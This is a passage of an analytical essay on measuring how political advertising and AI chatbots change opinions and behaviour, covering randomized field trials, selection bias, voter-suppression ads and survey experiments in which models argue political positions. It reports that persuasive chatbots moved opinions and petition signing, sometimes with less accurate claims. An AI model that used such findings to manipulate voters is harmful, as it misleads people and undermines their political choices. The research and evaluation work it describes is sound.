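*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* lists five corrections, none of which changes a conclusion. One corrects the size of the audience, which the article had given as "1,993,216 million". Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced the results from the original data and code. They also tried a causal forest, a machine-learning method for estimating how effects vary from person to person, and it gave a larger and statistically significant average effect. They attribute the difference to the method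 and do not think it undermines the original findings. Still, when an effect is this close to the limit of what a trial can detect, a reasonable change of method can determine whether there appears to be an effect.

The trial was also nearly impossible to analyse. Acronym had no operational reason to keep a list of the people it targeted, and it overhauled its data systems during the campaign. The researchers could analyse a subset only because an employee happened to have saved a list in February 2020, and that subset excluded everyone over 55. A campaign that does not plan for measurement from the start may be impossible to evaluate later, however many people it reaches.

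### Removing political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram

Acronym's campaign added to a large amount of other advertising. According to the errata, it accounted for 0.68% of what advertisers spent on federal races on Facebook between February and election day. The trial could therefore provide little evidence about the effects of political advertising as a whole.

In a study by Allcott and colleagues, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with other advertisements for the last six weeks before the 2020 election. The study had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, including the control groups. Because everything else in the feed stayed in place, this isolates advertising better than having people deactivate their accounts, as *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason,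 2024) did.

The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week. Most of the presidential ones came from the user's own side, and they were more often for fundraising than for persuasion. Removing all political advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, participation, opinions of Trump, turnout or vote choice. For a third group on Facebook, the researchers removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using lists of people or data about them. In that group, Trump's net vote appeared to rise by 2.7 points (P = 0.007). But removing all political advertisements, including the targeted ones, changed it by only 0.5 points. The researchers concluded that the first result was probably due to chance, which is reasonable given that they tested nine main outcomes in three treatment groups.

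The article calls its confidence intervals tight and states that they exclude effects on turnout of more than "0.0069 percentage points". The supplement by Allcott and colleagues codes turnout as 0 or 1, so this figure is a proportion, equal to 0.69 percentage points. By the rule above, precision to 0.0069 percentage points would take hundreds of millions of survey respondents.

The figure also appears to limit only how much removing advertisements could have *raised* turnout. On Facebook, removing them changed self-reported turnout by −1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.7 and an interval from about −2.6 to +0.2, so the advertisements may have increased turnout by as much as 2.6 points. Among the 48% of participants whom the researchers could confidently match to official voting records, the estimated effect of seeing the advertisements was −0.9 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +1.3.

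The bound on vote choice needs the same correction. The article gives it as "0.027 percentage points", but it is a 2.7-point change in the gap between the two candidates, nearly nine times Biden's margin in Arizona. That would be a very large effect for six weeks of advertising on one platform, and this trial, among the best anyone has run, does not quite rule it out.

### What a vote costs

A campaign wants to know how many votes it gets for its money, and the Facebook data are consistent with very different answers. Allcott and colleagues estimated that the average partisan user saw 55 more presidential advertisements for their own side than for the other. At $25.10 per thousand impressions, these cost about $1.39. The estimated effect was 0.020 net votes per person, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. A new supporter counts as one net vote and a voter who switches sides counts as two.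 Dividing by the cost gives

0.020 / $1.39 = 14 net votes per $1,000

with an interval from −1 to 30. An earlier study of television advertising had estimated about six votes per $1,000, or $170 per vote. The Facebook advertisements may therefore have achieved nothing, or they may have been five times as cost-effective as television.

The effect on donations is just as uncertain. The interval for extra contributions per $1,000 spent includes zero but reaches $2,208, in which case donations alone would have more than paid for the advertisements. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the overall political impact was minimal at best, but that the advertisements may still have been worth buying because they were so cheap.

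The trial's standard error was about 0.011 net votes per person, so it could reliably detect the effect only if the advertisements won votes for about $41 each or less. To detect the effect of advertisements as cost-effective as television, it would have needed more than 400,000 survey respondents, about 17 times as many as it had.

Earlier trials were less precise still. Allcott and colleagues converted the results of five of them to the same scale:

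| Election | Net votes per 1,000 impressions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 (Facebook) | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Berlin state parliament, 2016 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Florida, US House, 2018 | −0.38 | 7.96 |
| Mexican municipalities, 2018 | 23.1 | 14.2 |

None of these estimates is twice its standard error, so none is significant by the usual two-sided test. But five of the six are positive, and the precision-weighted average of all six is 0.44 net votes per thousand impressions, with a standard error of 0.18 and an interval from about 0.1 to 0.8. Together, the trials may therefore be weak evidence of a small effect. This average should not carry much weight, since the 2020 trial supplies more than four-fifths of it and the elections have little in common. Trials that found nothing may also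 be missing because nobody published them.

In the 2012 trial, the political scientists David Broockman and Donald Green showed a legislative candidate's advertisements to voters on Facebook and then surveyed 2,984 people. Lewis and Rao used the trial's figures to illustrate their argument about advertising, and inferred that a trial would need about 400,000 people to reject the hypothesis that a vote costs $50. That number depends heavily on the price of the advertisements. The rule used here gives about the same number for a campaign that costs around 20 cents per voter.

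Allcott and colleagues estimate that Broockman and Green's campaign cost about $160 to show 19,377 voters an average of 36 impressions each, or less than one cent per voter. At that price, a campaign that spends $50 for each vote it changes would change about one vote in 6,000, and detecting this would take 165 million people in each group. At Facebook's 2020 prices, the same 36 impressions would cost 90 cents. Spending $50 per changed vote would then mean an effect of 1.8 points, which a trial with 14,000 people in each group could detect. As with cheap retail advertising, detecting the cheaper campaign's effect takes a larger trial, here roughly 12,000 times as large, even though the advertisements and the voters are the same.

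### Minimal effects or missed effects

Many political scientists think campaigns barely change how people vote in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017) make the best-known case for this in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They combined 40 earlier field experiments and found an average effect of zero on choice of candidate. They then ran nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was zero again. Campaigns could persuade some people months ahead, but according to Mother Jones's account of the study, the effect wore off by election day.

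Acronym's results fit this view, since 754 impressions per person had no clear effect on turnout. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore find it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertisements in 2016 changed the result by affecting who voted. Acronym spent about 60 times as much. Most of the researchers had worked for Acronym, which makes their finding somewhat more credible, because an organisation that raises money for advertising has little to gain from evidence that advertising has little effect.

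An average effect of zero can hide exceptions, though. Working America, one of the groups that Kalla and Broockman studied, ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which voters it could persuade, and then concentrated on them. According to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), this gained 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations in one state than targeting based on polls and intuition.

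A more basic objection is that these trials could have missed effects large enough to decide a close race. The central estimate from the Facebook trial was 14 net votes per $1,000. If that held in Arizona, a party that spent $1 million more than its opponent would gain 14,000 net votes, enough to have overturned Biden's margin. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the same party would lose about 1,000. This is not a forecast, because returns would probably fall as spending rose and the other side would respond. But because the trial cannot distinguish between these two outcomes, it cannot show that advertising is too weak to decide a close election.

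The two sides disagree less about the data than about what counts as a small effect. The trials are good evidence against the idea that online advertising moves presidential elections by many points, which much of the commentary after 2016 roughly assumed. They provide almost no evidence about effects of a few tenths of a point, which could reasonably be called minimal in a landslide but decisive in a race as close as Arizona's in 2020.

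The results also don't transfer easily to other elections. Voters in 2020 had strong opinions about both candidates and saw a lot of other political advertising. Allcott and colleagues note that advertisements may have larger effects earlier in a campaign, or where people's views of the candidates are less settled. Views are often less settled in primaries and local races, but those elections also have fewer voters, which limits the size of any trial.

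Studies without random assignment can use data from whole elections, and some report much larger effects. *The role of social media ads for election outcomes* (Bär, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel, 2025) analysed 21,641 political advertisements from the 2021 German election and estimated that about 200,000 additional impressions would raise a candidate's votes by 2.1%. For a candidate who would otherwise get 40,000 votes, that is 840 more. At the average rate in the randomized trials, 200,000 impressions would add about 90 net votes.

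## Why data without randomization cannot settle the question

A German candidate who could pay for 200,000 extra impressions in 2021 probably also had more money, volunteers and local support than one who could not. Some of the votes that Bär and colleagues associate with the advertisements may have come from those other advantages. Their estimate was about nine times what one would expect from the randomized trials. The gap may come partly from a real difference between elections and partly from *selection bias*, the error that arises when people who see a message already differ from those who don't.

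Even platforms' records on hundreds of millions of people cannot make up for the lack of a randomized trial, because a larger data set reduces only chance error. If the exposed and unexposed groups differed to begin with, they will still differ when each is a hundred times as large.

### How small a difference is enough

In the representative retail campaign from the Yahoo trials, a return of 25% required 35 cents of extra sales per person, against a standard deviation of $75. For two equal groups, the share of all the variation in sales that the advertisements account for, known as R², is

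R² = ¼ × (effect / standard deviation)² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² = 0.0000054

Everything else that affects what people buy accounts for the remaining 99.9995% of the variation in purchases. Without randomization, an analyst has to be sure that the people who saw the ads and those who didn't were alike in all these other factors. Lewis and Rao calculate that overlooking a factor with an R² of 0.000002 would severely bias the estimate.

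By the same formula, an R² of 0.000002 corresponds to a difference of about 21 cents per person. If the people who saw the advertisements would have spent 21 cents more anyway, the analyst will estimate an effect of 56 cents instead of 35, and a return of 100% instead of 25%. If they would have spent 21 cents less, the estimated return will be −50%. More data makes the analyst more confident without bringing the estimate any closer to the truth:

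| People in each group | Confidence interval for the ROI (true value 25%) |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 24% to 176% |
| 10 million | 76% to 124% |
| 100 million | 92% to 108% |

Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend suspicion whenever a method without randomization appears to be more precise than an experiment.

Selection bias is less of a problem where effects are large. Economists who study how much schooling raises wages also worry about it, since people who stay at school longer may differ in other ways. But Lewis and Rao cite an estimate that the bias is only about an eighth of the true effect, so these studies can still be useful.

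Advertisers make this problem worse by targeting people who are already more likely to buy. Lewis and Rao return to their half-cent advertisement, which breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. They suppose that the people it targets have a "10% higher baseline purchase probability" than others, which they call a very modest degree of targeting. They conclude that this selection effect is 600 times larger than the effect of the advertisement.

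That is true only if "10% higher" means ten percentage points, because 0.10 × 6,000 = 600. But finding a group whose chance of a purchase is, say, 15% rather than 5% would be remarkably good targeting. If 5% of people would buy anyway and the targeted group is 10% more likely to buy, its rate is 5.5%, which is higher by half a percentage point, or 30 times the advertisement's effect. With a baseline of 1%, the difference is six times the effect. The argument still holds at six times, because the company would conclude that an advertisement that only broke even had returned 600%. Lewis and Rao's published article calls selection bias "a crippling concern" for the methods that advertisers widely use.

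### Checking the methods against experiments

Those methods can be very simple. In a 2008 *Harvard Business Review* article, the president of comScore, a large data provider for advertisers, called measuring the effect of an online advertisement "straightforward". The company compared the purchases of people who had and hadn't seen the advertisement, and reported a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao point out that if this were right, advertising should have cost at least ten times as much as it did.

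One reason for such results is that people have to be online to see an online advertisement. Suppose half of a shop's customers go online on a given day. All of those who do see the shop's advertisement, and 2% of them buy something from its website. Customers who stay offline can't buy from the website that day, so when the two groups are compared, the advertisement will appear to have caused every purchase, even if it had no effect. Lewis, Rao and Reiley described this problem in 2011 and called it activity bias. Adjusting for what people usually do online doesn't remove it, because a person's online activity can vary from day to day.

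Search advertising has a similar problem. Someone who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine is very likely to buy shoes on eBay whether or not eBay pays for the link at the top of the page. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, economists at eBay, tested this by switching off its search advertisements. When eBay stopped paying for searches that included its name, most people clicked on the free link to eBay instead. For other searches, such as searches for a type of product, the economists randomized which regions saw the advertisements. According to Lewis and Rao, who cite a 2013 draft, the advertisements accounted for 0.44% of eBay's sales, with a confidence interval from −0.77% to 1.66%. To cover their cost, the advertisements needed to account for about 1.4%.

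The best estimate of the return was therefore −68%, but the top of the interval was +16%, so an experiment worth tens of millions of dollars could not quite rule out a profit. The experiment also showed that an ordinary regression on the same kind of data greatly overstated the effect of the advertisements, even with a full set of statistical controls, because eBay spent more on search advertising when people already wanted to buy.

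The trials on Facebook allow a broader check, because researchers can set aside the holdout group, analyse the remaining data as an advertiser without a trial would, and compare their estimate with the experimental result. MSI's *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* reports the first such comparison, which covered 15 US trials. It found that the usual matching and regression methods overestimated the effects of the advertisements. In half of the trials, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three, whichever method the researchers used.

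Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer later repeated the exercise with their 663 trials and better methods, including deep learning models that predicted who would see an advertisement and who would buy. In a draft of that study, the median error was 115 percentage points for early steps such as page views and 62 points for final steps such as purchases. The 62-point error was about ten times the median increase that the trials had found in final steps. In the representative Yahoo campaign, a 6% rise in sales gives a return of 50%. An estimate 62 points too high would put the rise at 68% and the return at 1,600%.

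Facebook's advertising system is designed to show advertisements to the people most likely to respond, and even with Facebook's own data the researchers could not fully correct for that selection. They suggested that methods without randomization may not work until platforms record more about the auctions that decide who sees what. Other researchers, using Microsoft's data, came close to the results of the company's randomized trials with a method that didn't use randomization. But without those trials, they could not have known that their method had worked.

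### Russian accounts and voter suppression

Nobody randomized who saw Russian propaganda during the 2016 US election, so research on its effects has had to use observational data, and the results conflict. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Twitter accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation. Ruck and colleagues found that every 25,000 additional retweets of the accounts predicted a one percent increase in Donald Trump's polls. Bail and colleagues found little evidence that interacting with the accounts changed political attitudes. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that the accounts' followers were overwhelmingly Republicans, with no evidence that exposure changed how people said they had voted.

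The first result could easily arise without any persuasion, since a good week for Trump would produce both more retweets and better polls. Eady and colleagues' result is more informative, mainly because the accounts could not have won over many new Trump voters if most of their followers already supported him. That is good evidence against a large effect on vote choice through Twitter. It does not rule out a small one, because selection can hide an effect as well as create the appearance of one. Kim and colleagues also object that the study inferred exposure from which accounts people followed, not from what they saw.

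Kim and colleagues did observe it. In the six weeks before the 2016 election, about 13,500 Americans used a browser tool that recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them. The researchers identified 59,771 voter suppression advertisements, about five per participant, from groups that had not reported their activities to the election authorities. Some told people to boycott the election or deceived them about it. The category also included ones that promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate from that candidate's own side. A data firm then matched the participants to official turnout records.

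Among people who saw at least one of these advertisements, 65.89% voted. Among those who saw none, turnout was 67.75% after the researchers reweighted the group to match on 35 characteristics, including race, income, party and past voting. The difference of 1.86 percentage points is statistically significant (P = 0.006), with a confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.2 points. However, Acronym's randomized trial ruled out an average fall in turnout of more than 0.3 points after 754 impressions per matched person. The difference here is six times that limit, after only about five advertisements. An advertisement that tells people not to vote may be much more potent than ordinary campaigning, but a gap this large should raise some doubt.

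Targeting is a form of selection, although Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection is not a problem because advertisers, not users, choose who sees an advertisement. The Internet Research Agency bought advertisements aimed at Facebook users interested in "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X", and those users may have differed from otherwise similar people in how they felt about both candidates. The gap in turnout is so small that an unmeasured difference accounting for less than 0.1% of the variation in turnout could produce all of it.

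The result also depends on the comparison group. The turnout gap was not significant when Kim and colleagues limited that group to people who saw other political advertisements, or to people who saw none. Seeing ordinary political advertisements was associated with higher turnout. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the two kinds of advertisement have opposite effects, which is possible. But campaigns also prefer to advertise to people who are likely to vote, so these people may have raised the average turnout of the group that saw no suppression advertisements.

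The researchers tried to rule out such explanations. A sensitivity analysis suggested that no plausible hidden factor was strong enough to explain the result, and a placebo test found little sign that exposure to the advertisements was associated with turnout in 2012, four years before anyone saw them. But a placebo test can only detect a bias larger than its own chance error. The standard error of the main result was about 0.7 points. If the test on 2012 turnout was similarly precise, it would reliably have detected only a bias of about two points or more, which is slightly larger than the entire effect.

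The turnout data have gaps as well. Voter files record who voted, but a participant missing from them may have stayed home or may not have been matched to their record. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in these cases. The resulting turnout is close to the national figure, but the model may still have been less accurate for one group than for the other.

Kim and colleagues' media brief presents the result as a 1.9% drop in turnout "across the population", equivalent to 4.7 million fewer votes. That number is 1.86% of about 253 million people, roughly every adult in the country, although many of the participants saw no such advertisements. The article compares it with Hillary Clinton's lead in the popular vote, which was about 2.9 million, not the 4.9 million the article gives. The brief also describes a "far more severe" effect among non-White voters in majority non-White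 counties of battleground states, whose turnout was 14.2 points lower than "that of their counterparts". Those counterparts were White voters in mostly White counties of other states who had not seen the advertisements. The two groups differ in race and location as well as exposure, and White turnout was about 12 points higher than non-White turnout nationally, so most of the 14.2-point gap may have nothing to do with advertising.

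The article makes more cautious claims than the brief. It calls the average effect marginal and acknowledges that causal inference from observational data is inherently limited. Its evidence is much stronger on targeting than on turnout, because finding out who received the advertisements does not require knowing what those people would have done without them. Non-White voters in the contested areas received more of the advertisements, even after adjusting for income, education and party. A regulator could act on that finding without an estimate of how many votes the advertisements suppressed.

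### People who ask chatbots

The same difficulties apply to AI, and some of them are worse. The age gap in the Pew survey, 11% against 4%, is enough to create a misleading difference between chatbot users and non-users. Suppose there are as many adults under 50 as older adults, and a candidate is supported by 56% of the younger group and 46% of the older one. About 73% of chatbot users will then be under 50, compared with 48% of non-users. The candidate will have 53.3% support among users and 50.8% among non-users, a gap of 2.5 points, even if no chatbot has ever changed anyone's mind.

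An analyst can adjust for age more easily than for a person's reason for consulting a chatbot. Taylor, the Los Angeles voter, consulted Claude because Taylor was undecided. Undecided voters are more likely to change their minds with or without a chatbot, so a survey that questions people twice may well find that chatbot users changed their minds more often. Others ask about a candidate because they have just watched a debate or read about a scandal. If the debate changes their vote, the chatbot will appear to have caused the change. This is the political version of activity bias, and as with shopping, a person's usual habits don't predict it well.

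Companies that sell AI persuasion can produce flattering numbers in the same way. A texting firm could probably report truthfully that voters who exchanged ten messages with its chatbot turned out at a higher rate than those who never replied, because people willing to text a campaign ten times are already unusually interested in politics. Advertising firms make a similar mistake when they credit an advertisement with every purchase that follows a click. They can also err by assuming that an advertisement nobody clicked had no effect. Lewis and Reiley showed that online advertisements can increase sales in physical shops, which click data usually miss. Similarly, a voter who reads a chatbot's text and never answers may still be influenced by it.

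Before-and-after polls avoid comparing users with non-users, but they can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened between the polls. If a candidate gains two points during a month in which a rival's campaign adopts chatbots, the chatbots may have been useless, or they may have kept the gain from reaching three. Comparing states with heavy and light chatbot use helps only if opinion in both would otherwise have moved in parallel. States with many chatbot users are likely to be younger and more urban, so national news may affect them differently.

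Researchers who claim that chatbots changed turnout in 2026 could see how large this problem is by applying the same method to the same people's voting records from 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after that year's midterm elections, so it cannot have affected who voted in them. If chatbot users also appear to have been affected in 2022, the method is picking up a difference that already existed. Finding no such effect would be reassuring but would not rule out differences that had emerged since, such as a new interest in politics that led people both to vote and to ask a chatbot about it. An outage or a ban that cuts some people off from a chatbot for reasons unrelated to their politics would provide better evidence.

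## What experiments with persuasive chatbots have found

Researchers can avoid selection bias by recruiting paid participants and randomly choosing which of them talk with a persuasive chatbot. Since 2025 they have done this with well over 100,000 people. In these survey experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes usually changes stated opinions by several points or more, a much larger effect than field trials have found for political advertising. The experiments are the strongest evidence that AI can persuade people, but they cover only people who have agreed to talk with it.

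### How far a conversation moves opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which is the one with 76,977 participants that Bengio and colleagues list. UK adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on one of 707 political issues. They then discussed the issue with one of 19 AI models, which was told to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

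The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to the control group. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 points and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. These are points on a scale of agreement, so a 12-point effect doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. Many may have become slightly more favourable without crossing the midpoint. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

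Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by more than three points, because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

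Opinions of presidential candidates are harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election for *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale and that about a third of this, or about one point, remained a month later.

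The chatbots were most effective with people who initially opposed their candidate. According to the think tank AEI, the chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the effects were larger still in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Effects exceeded ten points in a Massachusetts experiment about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. This fits the field trials, which gave reason to expect larger effects where people's views are less settled.

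In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41–52% more effective. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that written messages can change opinions even on polarized subjects such as an assault weapons ban. Campaigns may therefore get much of the effect of a conversation from one-way messages.

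### Chatbots compared with human persuaders

A chatbot's large effect matters less if campaigns could already achieve it with a video. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with videos in two experiments in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In the first, 5,198 Americans either talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised the share who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately afterward and about 5 points after five weeks.

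The main outcome in that experiment was the average of three related questions, each on a five-point scale. The chatbot's effect on this average was 0.363 points at first and 0.206 after five weeks, or about 9 and 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. So 57% of the effect on the average remained, compared with about 38% of the effect on the single question. Estimates of how quickly persuasion fades can therefore depend heavily on which outcome a researcher chooses.

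The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was again no more persuasive than the videos.

More recent models were more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. On immigration, the first four models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least.

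This immigration result is the study's only randomized comparison between chatbots and an advertisement. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from their 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two studies' participants. They left advertisements out of the second experiment, which tested the newest models. Lin and colleagues' comparison with advertising is also indirect, because it relies on earlier experiments with other participants.

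The 2026 benchmark attributes the improvement to more capable models, which is plausible, but the chatbots also wrote more, typically 614 words in the first 2026 experiment compared with fewer than 300 in 2025. The instructions also differed, and they can matter as much as the model. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points, although similar instructions had made models more persuasive in the *Levers* study. The benchmark measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so it is unknown whether the newer models' advantage lasts.

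A video can't answer questions, so a skilled person in conversation is a harder test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All the conversations were in text. The effects below are on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation about something non-political:

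| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13–14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Campaign texts are usually short, so a texting chatbot's main advantage over a very skilled volunteer may be the number of conversations it can hold.

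### Signing petitions and giving money

All these results concern what people say they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots also change what people do. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in total, models from four companies tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on topics such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. A fifth of participants discussed something neutral with an AI instead. Afterwards everyone could sign the petition by entering their name and email address, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step.

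In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. The conversation in the first experiment also increased donations to the organization behind the petition, by an average of eight pence. In the debating study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

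Participants could sign a petition in a minute, as soon as the conversation ended, whereas voters have to act on their intentions days or weeks later. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, but changed attitudes mostly among those who didn't. A chatbot may therefore get people to act without changing their minds.

This could explain the study's most surprising result, that the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers compared each experimental condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. In the first experiment, which had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of instructions), the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, which had eight conditions, each with a different persuasion strategy, it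 was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

These correlations are much less certain than the average effects, because here the sample size is the number of conditions, however many thousands of people took part. The usual approximation for a correlation r across k conditions is

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(k − 3)

The confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. Even combined, the two experiments are consistent with a correlation of about 0.5. Each condition in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, so its estimated effect on signing could easily be off by two percentage points, and such errors pull a correlation towards zero. Still, a very close relationship would probably have been visible. Across the same 15 conditions, the effect on attitudes had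 a correlation of 0.87 with how much participants said they had learned.

Comparisons of particular strategies provide better evidence because each includes at least a thousand people. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. Some strategies had no significant effect on support, but all eight raised signing by at least 16 points.

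An evaluator who measured only attitudes would therefore have concluded that some of these strategies didn't work. Safety testing could have the same problem. If a company compares two versions of a model and releases the one that changes attitudes less, it may not have reduced the model's effect on behaviour, and may even have increased it. Attitude tests can still show that a model is persuasive, and they matter when the concern is what people believe. But they are a poor basis for deciding which model or technique is most likely to make people act.

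Counting a chatbot's manipulative tactics is also an unreliable way to measure its influence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, and measured both beliefs and behaviour. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was at influencing people. Reducing those tactics may be worthwhile for its own sake, but it might not make the model less influential.

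### Why these effects are easy to detect

A survey experiment can detect a chatbot's effect with very few people. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the sample-size rule used throughout gives, for a 12-point effect,

N = 18 × (20/12)² = 50 people in each group

The experiments have thousands of participants mainly because they compare models and prompts. Detecting a two-point difference between two prompts, for example, takes 1,800 people in each group.

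A standard deviation of 20 points is realistic. The experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had about 500 people per group and a standard error of about 1.2 points, which implies a standard deviation of 19 or 20 points after adjusting for participants' earlier opinions. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, this adjustment removes 0.8² = 64% of the variance, compared with at most 40% in the Yahoo trials. The study then needs little more than a third as many people as it would without the adjustment.

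Payment also ensures that nearly everyone in the treated group has the conversation. In the petition experiments, only 3–4% of people dropped out after random assignment. If half the treated group had ignored the chatbot, the experiments would have needed four times as many people to detect the same effect. In the trial of Acronym's campaign, by contrast, Facebook could not even match 40% of the targeted voters to accounts.

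Finally, researchers usually measure opinions within minutes of the conversation, when the effect is likely to be largest. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, detecting it takes about six times as many people in each group. A third of the participants in the first Chen experiment did not complete the follow-up survey, so a study of lasting effects has to recruit even more people.

### What may not carry over to real campaigns

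It is hard to say how much smaller the effects would be without these advantages. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate how effective a persuasive video would be as a YouTube advertisement, compared with its effect in a survey experiment. The median answer was 14%, but the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Applied to the 13-point effect of the teacher's video, they give:

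| Share of the effect that carries over | Effect (percentage points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8 | 740 |
| 14% | 1.8 | 14,000 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 2.7 million |

The experts therefore disagreed about whether a trial of the same video would need hundreds of people or millions. Their estimates were for video, and no comparable figure exists for chatbots.

The participants may also be unusual. Many came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, Prolific users seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who had reached the chatbot through an ad on Meta's platforms. Results also vary between countries, and Akbulut and colleagues warn that findings from one region may not apply to another.

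The choice of issue can also make a large difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade. In the second 2026 benchmark experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 26.2 points when it argued for a higher minimum wage or in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, and 11.8 points when it argued against them. The chatbots may be better at arguing for liberal policies, or the conservatives on Prolific may be easier to persuade. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each participant heard the case against their own view.

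Participants also usually hear only one side. Vargiu and Nai point out that in real politics, many opposing messages compete for attention and people can avoid the ones they dislike. An experiment with a single conversation can't measure how much of the conversation's effect would remain under those conditions.

Asking people how persuasive a message seems is cheaper than running these experiments. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings when it classified its o1 model as a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. But Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that perceived persuasiveness rarely correlates with actual effects. This could be because people give high ratings to arguments they already agree with, which can do little to change their minds. Even experienced professionals are poor at predicting which political messages will work. Ratings may therefore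 overstate or understate a model's influence, and adding more raters would not correct the error.

### What people know about the chatbot

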